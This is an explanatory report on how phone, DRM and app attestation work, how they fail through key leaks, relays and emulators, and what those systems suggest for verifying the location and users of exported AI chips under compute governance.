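# Mobile and DRM device attestation tied to accounts as precedents for compute governance

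## What device attestation proves and why chip regulators want it

In device attestation, a machine sends a signed statement about its identity or state to a remote party, which checks it, usually before providing a service. Phones attest to banks and app makers, game consoles to online gaming networks, and card terminals to payment companies. The companies that run these systems often also tie the device to a user's or merchant's account. Governments are now considering a similar pairing for the specialised chips that train and run AI models, as part of compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the computing power it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for compute governance: outsiders can detect large training runs because they need physical sites and a great deal of electricity; states can restrict access to advanced chips;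 and anyone with the right instruments can count a chip's operations.

### What regulators cannot see

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Exporters check buyers against its list of restricted organisations and collect documents naming the end user. Neither exporters nor officials have a reliable way to learn who holds the chips after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it.

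In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that three men had used a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers in 2024 and 2025. According to prosecutors, false records named that company as the end user, while a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for China. The men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later government inspection, one of them and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas. The alleged "fixer", Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder of the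 server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors charged alongside Sun, denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

Attestation appeals to inspectors because a secret key inside a working chip, unlike a sticker, can't be removed with warm air. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and a signed answer from a powered-on chip as confirmation. The replicas would have failed the signed-answer test at once. In another case that CNAS describes, a smuggler put 2,400 real chips into a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. The test would have helped less there, because every chip could have answered correctly on the day of the inspection.

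Regulators are concerned with who uses chips remotely as well as where the chips are. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even though shipping those chips to the company required a licence. BIS (2026) presented its new rule, in force since 19 November, as a way to close that route.

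The rule makes the licence requirement depend on who the data centre's customers are. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure of chip speed, added up across one data centre or several linked ones. The rule also covers later changes of use, so installed chips can become subject to the licence requirement without being moved if the operator takes on a different customer. Headquarters already mattered for sales. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips meant for companies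 with a parent in those countries, wherever the chips were going.

Regulators currently fill this gap with know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which require a supplier to establish who a customer is and who owns it before providing a service. For computing power, Ansari lists the customer's identity, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key personnel and its stated purpose. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes "rigorous" KYC procedures by the recipient a condition of certain chip exports to China, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Better paperwork would not remove the limits of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald class KYC as a pre-export screen that cannot serve as continuous monitoring, and Ansari points out that a customer refused by one cloud provider can spread its work over several others. According to Ansari,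 export controls also depend on checking end use and end users after the sale, but do not themselves provide a way to do so.

### One attestation, step by step

Attestation products differ in detail but share a pattern. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes it for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical specifications. In this pattern, a device makes a statement about itself, a verifier checks the statement and issues a verdict, and a service acts on the verdict.

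1. At manufacture, the device receives an attestation key: a secret key, held in protected hardware, with which it will sign statements about itself. The factory may generate the key and copy it in, or the device may generate its own and release only the matching public key. The maker signs a certificate for that public key.
2. When the device later asks for a service, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, *n*.
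3. The device measures its software. The first code to run computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the next piece before starting it, that piece does the same for its successor, and so on up to the operating system. Call the collected result *m*. Many devices do this at start-up and store the result.
4. The device signs *n* and *m* together with the attestation key.
5. It returns the signature with a certificate chain, the series of signatures that links its own key to a root key held by the manufacturer or platform owner.
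6. The verifier checks that the chain ends at a root key it trusts, that the signature is valid, that *n* is the number it sent, and that *m* matches a list of approved values. It also checks for revocation, which means that someone with authority over a key has declared it no longer valid.
7. The service receives the verdict and decides what to do. It may grant access, refuse it, or allow small payments and block large ones.

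The random number prevents replay, in which an attacker records one good answer and keeps resending it. It shows that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues note that the measured values may be much older. A phone that started up clean at eight and was compromised at nine may still present its eight o'clock measurement at ten.

The chain of measurements starts at the root of trust, the first hardware or code in a device. Everything else depends on the root of trust being correct, but nothing measures it, so the verifier has to take the maker's word for it. If an attacker can change what the root of trust does, the device will sign a false measurement *m* with a valid key.

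Who runs the verifier also matters. The service can forward the device's statement to a verifier and wait for a reply, or the device can fetch a signed verdict from the verifier and present it to the service. Either way, the service relies on someone else to maintain the list of approved software and to revoke keys promptly.

### Four different claims

People who propose attestation for chips often have four claims in mind at once:

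- the device claim: this is a genuine device from a particular maker;
- the software claim: it runs approved software;
- the location claim: it is in a particular place;
- the user claim: a particular person or firm is using it.

Ordinary attestation supports the device claim and the software claim but not the other two, because the maker installs the key before the device has a buyer or a destination, and the measurement covers code. Neither the key nor the code changes when someone carries a phone across a border or hands it to a stranger.

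Birkholz and colleagues give an everyday example of the problem. A company that checks laptops before letting them onto its network wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The maker's certificate helps to identify the device but may not be enough to authorise it, and the company needs a record of its own machines.

Attesting that an AI chip runs approved software also doesn't normally show what the chip is being used for. "Approved software" will normally mean the chip's firmware, the low-level code that operates it, and approved firmware will run a weather simulation or a forbidden training run equally well. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat end use, meaning what the customer does with the computing power, separately from location and user.

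For the location claim, a device could include a position reading in the data it signs. The signature would show that the device reported that position, but the position could be wrong if someone had fed the device false signals. Delay-based location verification instead measures response time. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its attestation key and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time limits how far away it can be. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have suitable keys, and the proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported chips.

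### Account binding

Services usually obtain the user claim through account binding, in which the service records a link between a particular device and a particular user, merchant or customer account. The device's maker doesn't need to know about this record.

Suppose a woman opens a bank account on her phone. The bank checks her passport, which is the know-your-customer (KYC) step. Its app then has the phone create a new key in protected hardware, and an attestation shows the bank's server that the key is in a genuine phone with approved software. The server stores the public key with her account. The next time she logs in, the server sends a random number, the phone signs it with the new key, and the server checks the signature against the stored public key. The signature doesn't contain her name, which the bank knows from the passport check and links to the key only through its own database.

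If she gives the phone and its PIN to her brother, every check still succeeds. A fingerprint reader narrows this gap. In FIDO, a widely used login standard, the phone checks the finger, and attestation can assure the server that the part of the phone doing the checking is trustworthy. But the phone compares the finger with one that somebody enrolled earlier, and the server cannot verify whose finger that was. Some systems also limit binding deliberately. With direct anonymous attestation, a device can show that it belongs to a large set of genuine devices without revealing which one it is, so a service that wants to recognise it again needs another identifier.

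A chip registry would work like the bank's database, linking each chip's public key to a company. It would contain any errors the KYC check missed. In the New York case, a registry that relied on the order papers would have linked real servers to the Southeast Asian company, just as the false records did. Any warning would have had to come from other evidence, such as chips that stopped responding or responded too slowly for their supposed location.

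### How attestation fails

The most common worry with phones is modified software. Rooting or jailbreaking a device means gaining control of its operating system that its maker did not grant. If the measurements work, attestation catches this, because *m* changes and the verifier rejects it. Attestation fails when the attacker takes control after the measurement, or at a level below it, and the device keeps signing approved values. The software claim is then false, but the device claim still holds because the hardware is genuine.

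An emulator is software that imitates a physical device. It can copy a phone's model name, serial number and screen size, but it has no attestation key, so it can fool only services that accept weaker evidence than a signature from protected hardware. When it fools a service, the device claim is false, and the software claim is unreliable because the emulator's author can make it report any measurement.

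Key theft means obtaining a device's attestation key. The thief can then sign any measurement for any machine, including an emulator, with a valid certificate chain, so attestation no longer proves the claims about the device or its software. Claims about location and user may also fail if they depend on the same key. For example, a thief could place a small computer in an approved country and have it sign for a chip that is somewhere else, or log in to an account that the service had bound to that key.

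In a relay, an attacker passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and returns its answer. The device that signed has a safe key and approved software, but the service may be dealing with a different machine. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require that a verifier be able to tie a statement to the machine it describes. A relay defeats a location claim that rests on the signature alone, since a machine in Malaysia can forward challenges to a chip in China. It can also defeat the user claim, if a stranger sends requests with signatures from a customer's device. Relaying takes time, however, and delay-based verification relies on that delay.

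### What to ask of each system

By Avellar and Grunewald's standard for chip controls, a check can be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even though evasion remains possible. This standard is more useful than a list of successful attacks, which would make every attestation system look worthless because researchers or criminals have broken most of the famous ones. Comparing phones, consoles, payment terminals and chips by this standard requires answering five questions.

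The protection a device needs depends on who might attack it. A bank's customer usually wants the bank's checks to work, but a console's owner may want to defeat the console's checks, and has unlimited time with the machine at home. Birkholz and colleagues describe protections that range from simple separation between programs to special hardware that resists an attacker who opens the chip or disturbs its power supply. CNAS warns that commercial products generally do not aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari distinguishes between commercial actors, non-state groups and nation states, and argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, because making it impossible is too demanding a goal.

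The New York prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. An attack on device attestation that is far too expensive for someone who wants to cheat at a video game could be a minor business expense for smugglers operating at that scale.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how keys are issued and checked. If each device has its own key and the verifier keeps a list of individual devices, a thief can impersonate only one device. If many devices share a key, or the verifier accepts any key certified under the maker's root without counting how often each one appears, thieves can supply a whole market with copies of one stolen key. A leak at the factory where the maker installs the keys could be even worse.

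How fast the maker can respond depends on the type of failure. It can revoke a stolen key quickly once it knows of the theft, though revoking a shared key also locks out honest owners. It can often fix flawed software with an update, but a flaw in permanent code at the root of trust may last as long as the hardware.

Linking attestation to an account lets the service refuse a particular account holder and notice oddities such as one device key appearing under a thousand names. How much a ban hurts depends on the cost of a new identity. A banned player may lose years of purchases along with the account, while a banned chip buyer, by CNAS's figures, needs a few thousand dollars and another shell company.

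## Android phones: Play Integrity and the keys behind it

Android is a useful first test of attestation because several companies share control of it. Google develops the operating system and certifies the keys, while Samsung, Xiaomi and many others build most of the phones. The maker of a banking app or a game can check what the app is running on by using Play Integrity, a Google service that gathers evidence from the phone and returns a verdict. Google is the verifier, and the app's own server decides what to do with the verdict. Play Integrity relies on key attestation, in which protected hardware in the phone signs statements with a key whose certificate chain ends at a Google root. Apple has a comparable service for iPhones.

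The person trying to defeat these checks is often the phone's owner. Some people root their phones or install a different operating system and still want their banking app to work. Fraudsters may instead want to pass off a rack of emulators as a thousand customers.

### From SafetyNet to Play Integrity

Google introduced its earlier service, SafetyNet, in 2017. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) describes how it worked. Google's software on the phone ran a set of checks and sent the results to Google's servers, which returned a signed reply for the app's server to verify. The reply contained two yes-or-no verdicts. The first, "basicIntegrity", was a loose test for tampering. The second, "ctsProfileMatch", showed whether the phone matched a model that had passed Google's compatibility tests.

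SafetyNet worked only if developers set it up correctly. The app's server was supposed to create the random number for each check and verify the signature on the reply. Some developers let the app do this on the phone, where anyone who controlled the phone could tamper with the result.

Google launched Play Integrity in February 2022 and announced SafetyNet's retirement that June. Google planned to switch SafetyNet off on 30 June 2024, according to its *Discontinuing the SafetyNet Attestation API*, but kept it running until January 2025. Apps that call SafetyNet now get an error, according to Google's *About the SafetyNet Attestation API deprecation*.

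A Play Integrity reply covers the app and the account as well as the device. The app verdict shows the developer whether the request came from an unmodified copy of the app that Google Play recognises. Google signs and encrypts the whole reply, so the phone's owner cannot read or alter it on its way to the developer's server.

Developers can request a verdict in two ways. In a classic request, the developer's server supplies a random number and Google assesses the phone afresh, which is slow. In a standard request, which Google added in July 2023, the phone stores some of the evidence in advance, so the verdict arrives faster but relies partly on older evidence. The verdict includes a hash of the action, such as a payment, so that an attacker can't attach it to a different one. Google also handles the protection against replay, which leaves developers with less to get wrong.

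Play Integrity doesn't block anyone itself. The app's developer decides how to treat a doubtful phone, and might refuse it, ask its user for more proof of identity, or put it on a multiplayer server with other doubtful phones.

### What the three verdicts require

Play Integrity has three device verdicts: basic, device and strong. On Android 12 and earlier, only some of the evidence comes from protected hardware. In May 2025 Google began requiring hardware-backed evidence for all three verdicts on Android 13 and later, according to its *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. Two of the verdicts depend on the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. A locked bootloader starts only software with an accepted signature, and owners usually have to unlock it to install something else.

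| Verdict | What the phone must show | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Key attestation from a physical Android device | The owner may have rooted the phone or replaced its operating system |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android | The phone may have missed years of security updates |
| Strong | Everything the device verdict requires, and security updates from the last year | The phone may have flaws that came to light after its last update |

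The basic verdict is therefore evidence that the hardware is a real Android device, but not that it runs approved software. The device verdict is evidence of both. On recent versions of Android, an emulator can no longer get even the basic verdict without using a stolen key or a real phone.

The hardware requirement affected few honest users. Google estimated that basic and device verdicts would each become about 0.4 per cent less common, because nearly all of these phones already had the necessary hardware. Google also needed about 90 per cent fewer signals from each phone to produce the default verdict. Strong verdicts fell by an estimated 14.5 per cent, because many phones with good hardware were running old software and failed the new rule about security updates. Google tells developers who want the old meaning of "strong" on newer phones to accept the device verdict instead.

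Although hardware evidence is compulsory, Google can issue a temporary device verdict based on other signals when that evidence is unavailable. This prevents a fault in the key system from cutting customers off from their bank, but the bank is then relying on weaker evidence and may not realise it.

### Accounts and device recall

The account verdict shows a developer whether the user is licensed for the app, meaning that they installed or bought it on Google Play with their account. Since May 2025, a "licensed" verdict has also required Google Play to have installed or updated the copy of the app that makes the request. Google expected this change to reduce "licensed" verdicts by about 2.5 per cent.

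This is a weak form of account binding. It links an app to a Google account, but Google doesn't normally check a passport before opening one, and the developer doesn't learn who the account holder is. A bank still has to check the customer's identity and do its own binding.

Accounts are also easy to replace. A player banned from a game can wipe the phone, open a new Google account and return without being recognized. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* describes a feature, device recall, designed to address this. It gives each developer three bits of storage for each phone, enough for three yes-or-no flags or eight different labels. Google keeps the bits on its own servers, so they remain after the user reinstalls the app or resets the phone to factory settings.

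A developer could use one bit to record that a phone has already had a free trial and another to record serious abuse. The developer can set the bits up to 14 days after an integrity check, which helps if it discovers abuse late. All of the developer's apps share the same three values. Google stores the month and year of each change and deletes the record three years after anyone last read or wrote it. The developer never receives an identifier for the phone or its user, and Google forbids developers from using the bits to track people or to record characteristics such as age or location.

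With device recall, a banned user needs another phone as well as another account. This substantially raises the cost for someone abusing free trials, but not for an organised fraudster with a supply of cheap handsets. The feature works only for users with a Play licence. For everyone else, the developer gets no result and has to decide whether to treat its absence as suspicious.

Because the record belongs to the phone, it can also affect an innocent buyer when the phone is resold. Google therefore suggests that developers ignore or reset old flags. A register of AI chips would face the same problem, because a mark against a chip would pass to the next owner unless the register also recorded the sale.

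### Key attestation and the factory keys

The hardware evidence comes from key attestation, which developers can also use directly. When a bank enrols a customer's phone, for example, protected hardware in the phone creates a new key pair for the bank's app, and the phone's attestation key signs a certificate for the public key.

The certificate records whether the new key is in an isolated area of the main processor or in a separate tamper-resistant chip, whether the phone's bootloader is locked, and which Android version and security update the phone is running. It also names the app that requested the certificate. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers to check the certificate on a server and never on the phone, since a compromised phone could falsify the result.

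Some of these statements are stronger than others, because the protected hardware itself establishes the state of the bootloader but gets the app's name from the operating system. If an attacker takes over the operating system after the phone has started, the hardware may sign a false app name together with a true record of how the phone started.

Android attestation depends on a secret key that, for years, phone makers installed during manufacture. From Android 8.0 onwards, they had to put a "batch attestation key" from Google on every device (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). Google generated these keys and sent them to the manufacturers, and it now concedes in *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) that this exposed the secrets to mismanagement.

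Google protected users' privacy by putting each attestation key in at least 100,000 phones. A verifier could tell that a phone belonged to the batch but not which phone it was. If every phone had its own permanent key, any two app developers could compare the attestations they received and discover that they had the same customer.

Sharing one batch key among 100,000 devices protects privacy but weakens security. If a thief copies the key into other devices, the verifier cannot tell them from the genuine ones by key, no matter how many copies there are. Rejecting the key would also reject every genuine device in the batch.

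### How the keys leaked

Android developers call the package that contains these keys and certificates a keybox. *Leaked Keyboxes*, by A-SIT Plus, a company that publishes software for checking attestations, explains how keyboxes leaked. Many manufacturers stored the keybox as a file on the phone. Those that did this properly encrypted the file so that only that phone's protected hardware could open it, which made a copy useless anywhere else.

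The reference code and test tools for Android phones commonly include a mode that accepts unencrypted keys, so engineers can work on unfinished devices. Some manufacturers or their suppliers used unencrypted keyboxes, the files that hold these keys, outside controlled testing. Anyone who obtained one of these files could copy its key into another device. Google's certification rules forbid unencrypted keyboxes on phones for sale, but Google has no practical way to check every model automatically, so it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' own assurances.

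Attackers could obtain a key without defeating the protected hardware. Extracting a secret from a well-designed chip may require a laboratory, but copying an unencrypted file takes almost no effort. A single supplier's mistake could expose a key that worked at every service trusting the Google root.

A-SIT Plus thinks that leaked keys mainly help people who modify their own phones. With such a key, a modified phone can produce an attestation that it is locked and unmodified. Criminals who spread fake banking apps have less use for leaked keys, because they would need a steady supply of unrevoked ones and extra servers to route requests through. Tricking customers into giving up their passwords is cheaper. This argument holds only while attackers have an easier way in.

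Leaked keys have created a small market. Community reports suggest that a traded key, once widely used, typically lasts between a few days and a couple of weeks before Google revokes it. Sellers also advertise "VIP" keys that supposedly last for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism and considers many offers effectively scams. It also argues that not every factory key is likely to leak, because many older phones store their keys properly.

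### Revocation and its delays

Google's early attestation certificates each contained the web address of a revocation list. Barnes and Willden found that system too inflexible, and in 2019 Google replaced it with one public list for all Android attestation keys. Each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and can give a reason, such as a stolen key or a software flaw. Good keys don't appear on the list, so a server that doesn't check it will accept stolen keys along with good ones.

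Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, searching social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from security researchers. Google says it typically revokes a key within several days of discovering a leak. It considers how many phones a revocation would affect, and may wait longer if those phones can securely receive new keys.

The German government is designing a digital identity wallet, a phone app that will hold citizens' official identification. The interior ministry (BMI) complains in its *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept* that Google doesn't update its list of leaked keys often enough, and that leaked keys are regularly available in public while still valid. The wallet's operators therefore plan to keep their own list. They also want the app to look for signs of rooting while it runs, in case someone is using a key that has leaked only in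 private.

Both accounts can be true, because Google counts from the day it discovers a leak, while a service is exposed from the day somebody first misuses the key. A seller who supplies leaked keys to a few careful customers may delay discovery for a long time.

Google also has a reason to hesitate before revoking a stolen key. Suppose that 50 people are using one that belongs to a batch of 100,000 phones. Revoking it cuts off 2,000 legitimate phones for every person misusing the key, and the owners of those phones can't fix the problem themselves. Google can reduce the disruption by issuing temporary verdicts based on other signals, but all 100,000 phones will still show a revoked key to any service that checks attestations directly. Larger batches give users more privacy but make the decision to revoke harder.

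### Remote key provisioning

Google's remedy was to stop sending secret keys to factories. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes the replacement, remote key provisioning. Each phone creates a permanent key pair inside its protected hardware. The manufacturer collects only the public key and uploads it to Google, so the factory holds no attestation secret that could leak.

When the phone first connects to the internet, it creates a supply of attestation keys and sends Google a request to certify them, signed with its permanent key. Google checks the signature against the public key from the factory and returns certificates, which the phone stores until an app requests an attestation. The phone repeats the process when the certificates expire or the supply runs low.

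Each app receives a different attestation key, so apps can't recognise a phone by comparing keys, and Google no longer needs 100,000 phones to share a key to protect privacy. In 2022 Bires expected certificates to last up to two months. According to Google, the keys were changing every 14 days by August 2026.

These short lifetimes make revocation less important. If Google learns that a phone or a whole model has a serious flaw, it can stop issuing certificates, and the existing ones soon expire even if a service never checks the revocation list. Google can start issuing them again once the owner installs a fix, whereas under the old system the phone would have lost its only key. Google can also revoke a single phone's key without affecting other phones. The drawback is that the device has to contact Google regularly, which hardly matters for a phone but would matter for a machine kept offline.

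Google states that leaks of attestation keys affect only the older factory system. That is right about leaks from factories, which no longer have the secret, but someone might still steal a key from a phone. An attacker who extracted the permanent key from a phone's protected hardware could presumably keep requesting new certificates until Google noticed. But the attacker would have to defeat that particular phone's hardware, and would gain the identity of one phone instead of a key shared by 100,000.

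The privacy protections may make misuse harder to notice. Bires explains that Google separates the server that checks a phone's permanent key from the attestation keys the phone requests, so that Google cannot trace an attestation key back to the phone. If a service reports a misused certificate, Google should therefore be unable to identify the phone from that certificate alone. Phone users have good reason to want this protection, but it would hinder a regulator trying to identify which AI chip had signed a statement.

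The changeover has been slow. Bires announced remote provisioning as an option in Android 12 and expected it to become mandatory in Android 13. Google has required exclusive use of it only for phones that launch with Android 16. Older phones with factory keys can't exchange them and will keep using them until the phones are discarded.

In 2026 Google also changed the root key at the top of the chain. The new root began signing certificate chains on 1 February, and Google set 10 April as the deadline for all phones with remote provisioning to use it exclusively. Google's developer documentation gives both dates and announces a future root key designed to withstand quantum computers. After the April deadline, Bayton, a website about managing Android devices, warned that any verifier without the new root would reject most modern Android phones. Developers who used Play Integrity did not have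 to do anything, because Google handled the change.

Phones with factory keys still use the old root, so a service can now tell from the root alone whether a key was installed at the factory or provisioned remotely. It could require the new root for a large bank transfer and accept the old one for checking a balance. A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable for services with high security needs to prefer or require remote provisioning, though a strict rule would exclude honest people with older phones.

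### Genuine phones that answer for others

None of these improvements prevents a relay, in which a modified phone or an emulator gets its attestation from a genuine phone elsewhere. Google says it can't rule out that a phone with only a basic verdict is "acting as a proxy" for a virtual device, and the German wallet's designers list the same threat.

Revoking leaked keys doesn't stop this relay, because the genuine phone signs with its own key, which hasn't leaked. To stop it, Google or the service must first identify the phone that is answering for the others.

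Play Integrity can report, in four levels, roughly how many verdicts an app has requested on a phone in the past hour. The German designers count this among their defences against emulator farms and proxies. A phone that supplies verdicts for hundreds of emulators should stand out, but one that supplies them for three or four may look like a phone its owner uses heavily. The count therefore limits how many emulators each phone can support, and an operator who wants to run more has to buy more phones.

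Account binding helps when a bank has already linked a customer's account to a key in her phone, because a stranger then needs that phone and can't use just any genuine one. GrapheneOS, a project that develops a security-focused version of Android, recommends this kind of pairing because it depends on the security of one phone's hardware instead of the secrecy of every key under Google's root. But a fraudster who opens the account himself can enrol a phone that answers the checks for another device, and the bank will then link the account to the answering phone instead of the device he is using. Response times can expose a relay when a chip is supposed to be near a known server, but they help little with phones, which may be anywhere and on a slow mobile connection.

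### How many apps use the checks

Most Android apps don't use Play Integrity or SafetyNet. MacDonald and Herwig collected 125,421 apps in April 2025 and searched their code for traces of either service. In every group they looked at, roughly 90 per cent of apps had none. The groups were popular apps, games, banking, cryptocurrency and government apps, and a random sample.

| Group | Apps examined | Neither service | SafetyNet only | Play Integrity, with or without SafetyNet |
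|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 69,312 | 86.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 3.7% | 1.2% |

About three quarters of the banking apps that used either service, and 84.6 per cent of the government apps that did, had only SafetyNet, which Google had already switched off. These apps get an error whenever they call it. MacDonald and Herwig infer that the developers either never relied on the result for anything important or programmed the app to carry on without it; either way, the check no longer protects anything.

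Of the 106 government developers that had used SafetyNet, nine moved their apps to Play Integrity, seven removed SafetyNet without replacing it, and 90 left it in place despite two and a half years' notice of its shutdown. More than half of all the government apps had not been updated for at least that long.

Even the apps that contain Play Integrity may not use it to protect much. MacDonald and Herwig examined the code of some of these apps and found that about a third had it only because of a third-party library, such as a Google login tool. The library's check often protects the library provider's servers. Only 341 apps out of more than 7,300 had Play Integrity solely in code their own developers wrote.

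The researchers defined a banking app as one with "bank" in its technical name, which misses apps from banks that use only their brand, and they gave every app equal weight regardless of how many customers use it. They searched for code without running the apps, so they can't say how often an app requests a verdict or what its server does with it. They also left out phone makers' own services, such as Samsung's, and direct use of key attestation, though direct use is rare. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that apps request an attestation for fewer than 1 per cent of the keys they create.

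Banks also do not seem to be replacing attestation with other defences. Of the banking apps with Play Integrity, 86.0 per cent ran their own checks for signs of rooting, compared with 51.6 per cent of those without it.

Google reports in *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration* that apps with Play Integrity features have 80 per cent less unauthorised use, on average, than other apps. But developers choose whether to add Play Integrity, and those who do probably fight abuse in other ways too, so the service may account for only part of the difference.

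### GrapheneOS and the choice of approved software

GrapheneOS's developers object that Play Integrity fails secure phones and passes insecure ones. They publish their operating system mainly for Google's Pixel phones. After installing it, the owner can lock the bootloader again, and the phone's hardware can then attest that it is running an unmodified copy of GrapheneOS. The phone still fails the device and strong verdicts because GrapheneOS is not a certified manufacturer's version of Android.

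According to Google's Android Enterprise Community, a forum for business customers, the device verdict does not depend on security updates. A phone from a certified manufacturer can therefore pass without a recent update. A bank that relies on this verdict may accept a phone with years of known flaws and refuse an up-to-date phone running GrapheneOS.

GrapheneOS adds that Play Integrity passes some phones whose manufacturers shipped broken key attestation. In 2023, Daniel Micay of GrapheneOS also called the basic and device verdicts "weak, easy to bypass software checks". Since May 2025, both verdicts have required hardware evidence on Android 13 and later, which addresses much of this criticism for those versions. The criticism still applies to older versions, and perhaps to phones that receive temporary verdicts.

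GrapheneOS proposes that developers use key attestation directly. A phone's attestation certificate includes a fingerprint of the key that signed its operating system, and GrapheneOS publishes the correct fingerprints for each phone it supports. A bank could add these fingerprints to its list of approved software and get hardware evidence that a customer's phone runs genuine GrapheneOS, without needing a Play Integrity verdict from Google.

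The exclusion extends beyond hobbyists' banking apps to car controls and government services. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) collects several cases. Volkswagen owners with GrapheneOS reported this year that they could no longer control their cars from the company's app, and Volkswagen told them it did not support such systems. In February 2025, users of the EU's digital identity wallet asked its developers to remove the Play Integrity requirement, which they said shut them out of their own government documents. The EU's age-verification app drew the same criticism, and in *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a public discussion of its technical plans, a user urged the developers to drop the integration. People who want to keep their phones can't switch governments as easily as they can switch banks.

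Google bases its case on what certification covers. A certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's permission rules and comes with Google's malware scanner. Few app makers could examine every alternative operating system themselves. Direct key attestation would also give them more work, because they would have to check certificates correctly, follow changes of root key and add new fingerprints as GrapheneOS supports new phones. Google does most of this for developers who use Play Integrity. It also points out that developers decide how to respond to a verdict and may use key attestation instead.

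The strong verdict answers half of the objection by refusing phones without an update from the last year, but it still refuses GrapheneOS, however recently it was updated. GrapheneOS believes that the real obstacle is its refusal to license Google's apps, and accuses the apps that exclude it of "enforcing Google's business interests rather than security". Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and Google's service is convenient. But the hardware can already tell a genuine copy of GrapheneOS from a tampered one, so the exclusion results from Google's choice of what to approve, not from a limit of attestation. If governments rely on a chip maker to attest approved firmware, that maker will have a similar power over its customers.

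### Widevine and graded access

Streaming services face the same problem with old phones, and usually lower the video quality instead of refusing service. Many of them protect video on Android with Widevine, Google's system for preventing copying. At Widevine's highest level, L1, the phone decrypts and processes video inside protected hardware. At the lowest, L3, it does this in ordinary software, which is easier to attack. Services commonly reserve high-definition video for L1 phones and send lower-quality video to L3 phones.

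Streaming services must also decide when to stop serving a phone altogether. The 2022 study *WideLeak* found that some services on Android kept serving phones whose makers no longer updated them. Such services have a commercial reason to do this, because refusing an old phone may immediately lose them a paying subscriber, while sending it only low-quality video risks, at worst, a low-quality pirate copy.

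## iPhones: App Attest, DeviceCheck and Activation Lock

Leaked factory keys on Android showed the risk of having many companies handle the secrets behind one attestation system. Apple designs the iPhone's processor, writes its operating system and runs the server that certifies each phone, so no other phone maker can leak its keys. Apple offers app developers App Attest, which helps them check that a request comes from a genuine copy of their app, and DeviceCheck, which lets them mark phones used for fraud. Activation Lock ties a phone to its owner's account and prevents anyone else from setting it up.

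### App Attest, from key to signed request

App Attest, introduced with iOS 14 in 2020, is mainly a defence against altered apps. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) gives the example of a game that someone has modified with a cheat menu, so that it sends false scores to the developer's server.

The app first asks the phone to create a key pair. The private key stays in the Secure Enclave, a separate part of Apple's chips that protects sensitive data, and the app receives only an identifier for it. The developer's server then sends the app a random number. The phone combines this with data that the Secure Enclave recorded about the hardware at start-up and sends the result to Apple. If Apple's server accepts the result, it returns a certificate for the public key, and the app passes the certificate to the developer's server.

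The certificate tells the developer that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device, but not which one. The developer also gets a hash of the app's identity, which includes the developer's team number. iPhones run only signed apps, so anyone who alters an app has to re-sign it under their own identity, and the hash no longer matches. Since iOS 27, released this year, the developer can also see the app's version and whether the copy came from the App Store.

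App Attest allows fairly strict account binding. Apple's *Mitigate fraud with App Attest and DeviceCheck* explains that the server can link an attestation to a user's account by hashing the account number together with the random number. The server then stores the public key with the account. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* adds that the server should check that no other user already has the same key.

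All this happens once per installation. Afterwards the phone signs important requests with the same key, without contacting Apple. Each signed request, which Apple calls an assertion, includes a counter that goes up every time the key signs something. The server stores the last value it received. If an attacker records request number 41 and sends it again after number 42, the server can reject it.

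Signing takes time, so Apple recommends it for important but infrequent requests, such as downloading paid content, and warns that it may not suit a real-time game's constant traffic. A developer who follows this advice leaves most of the game's traffic unsigned.

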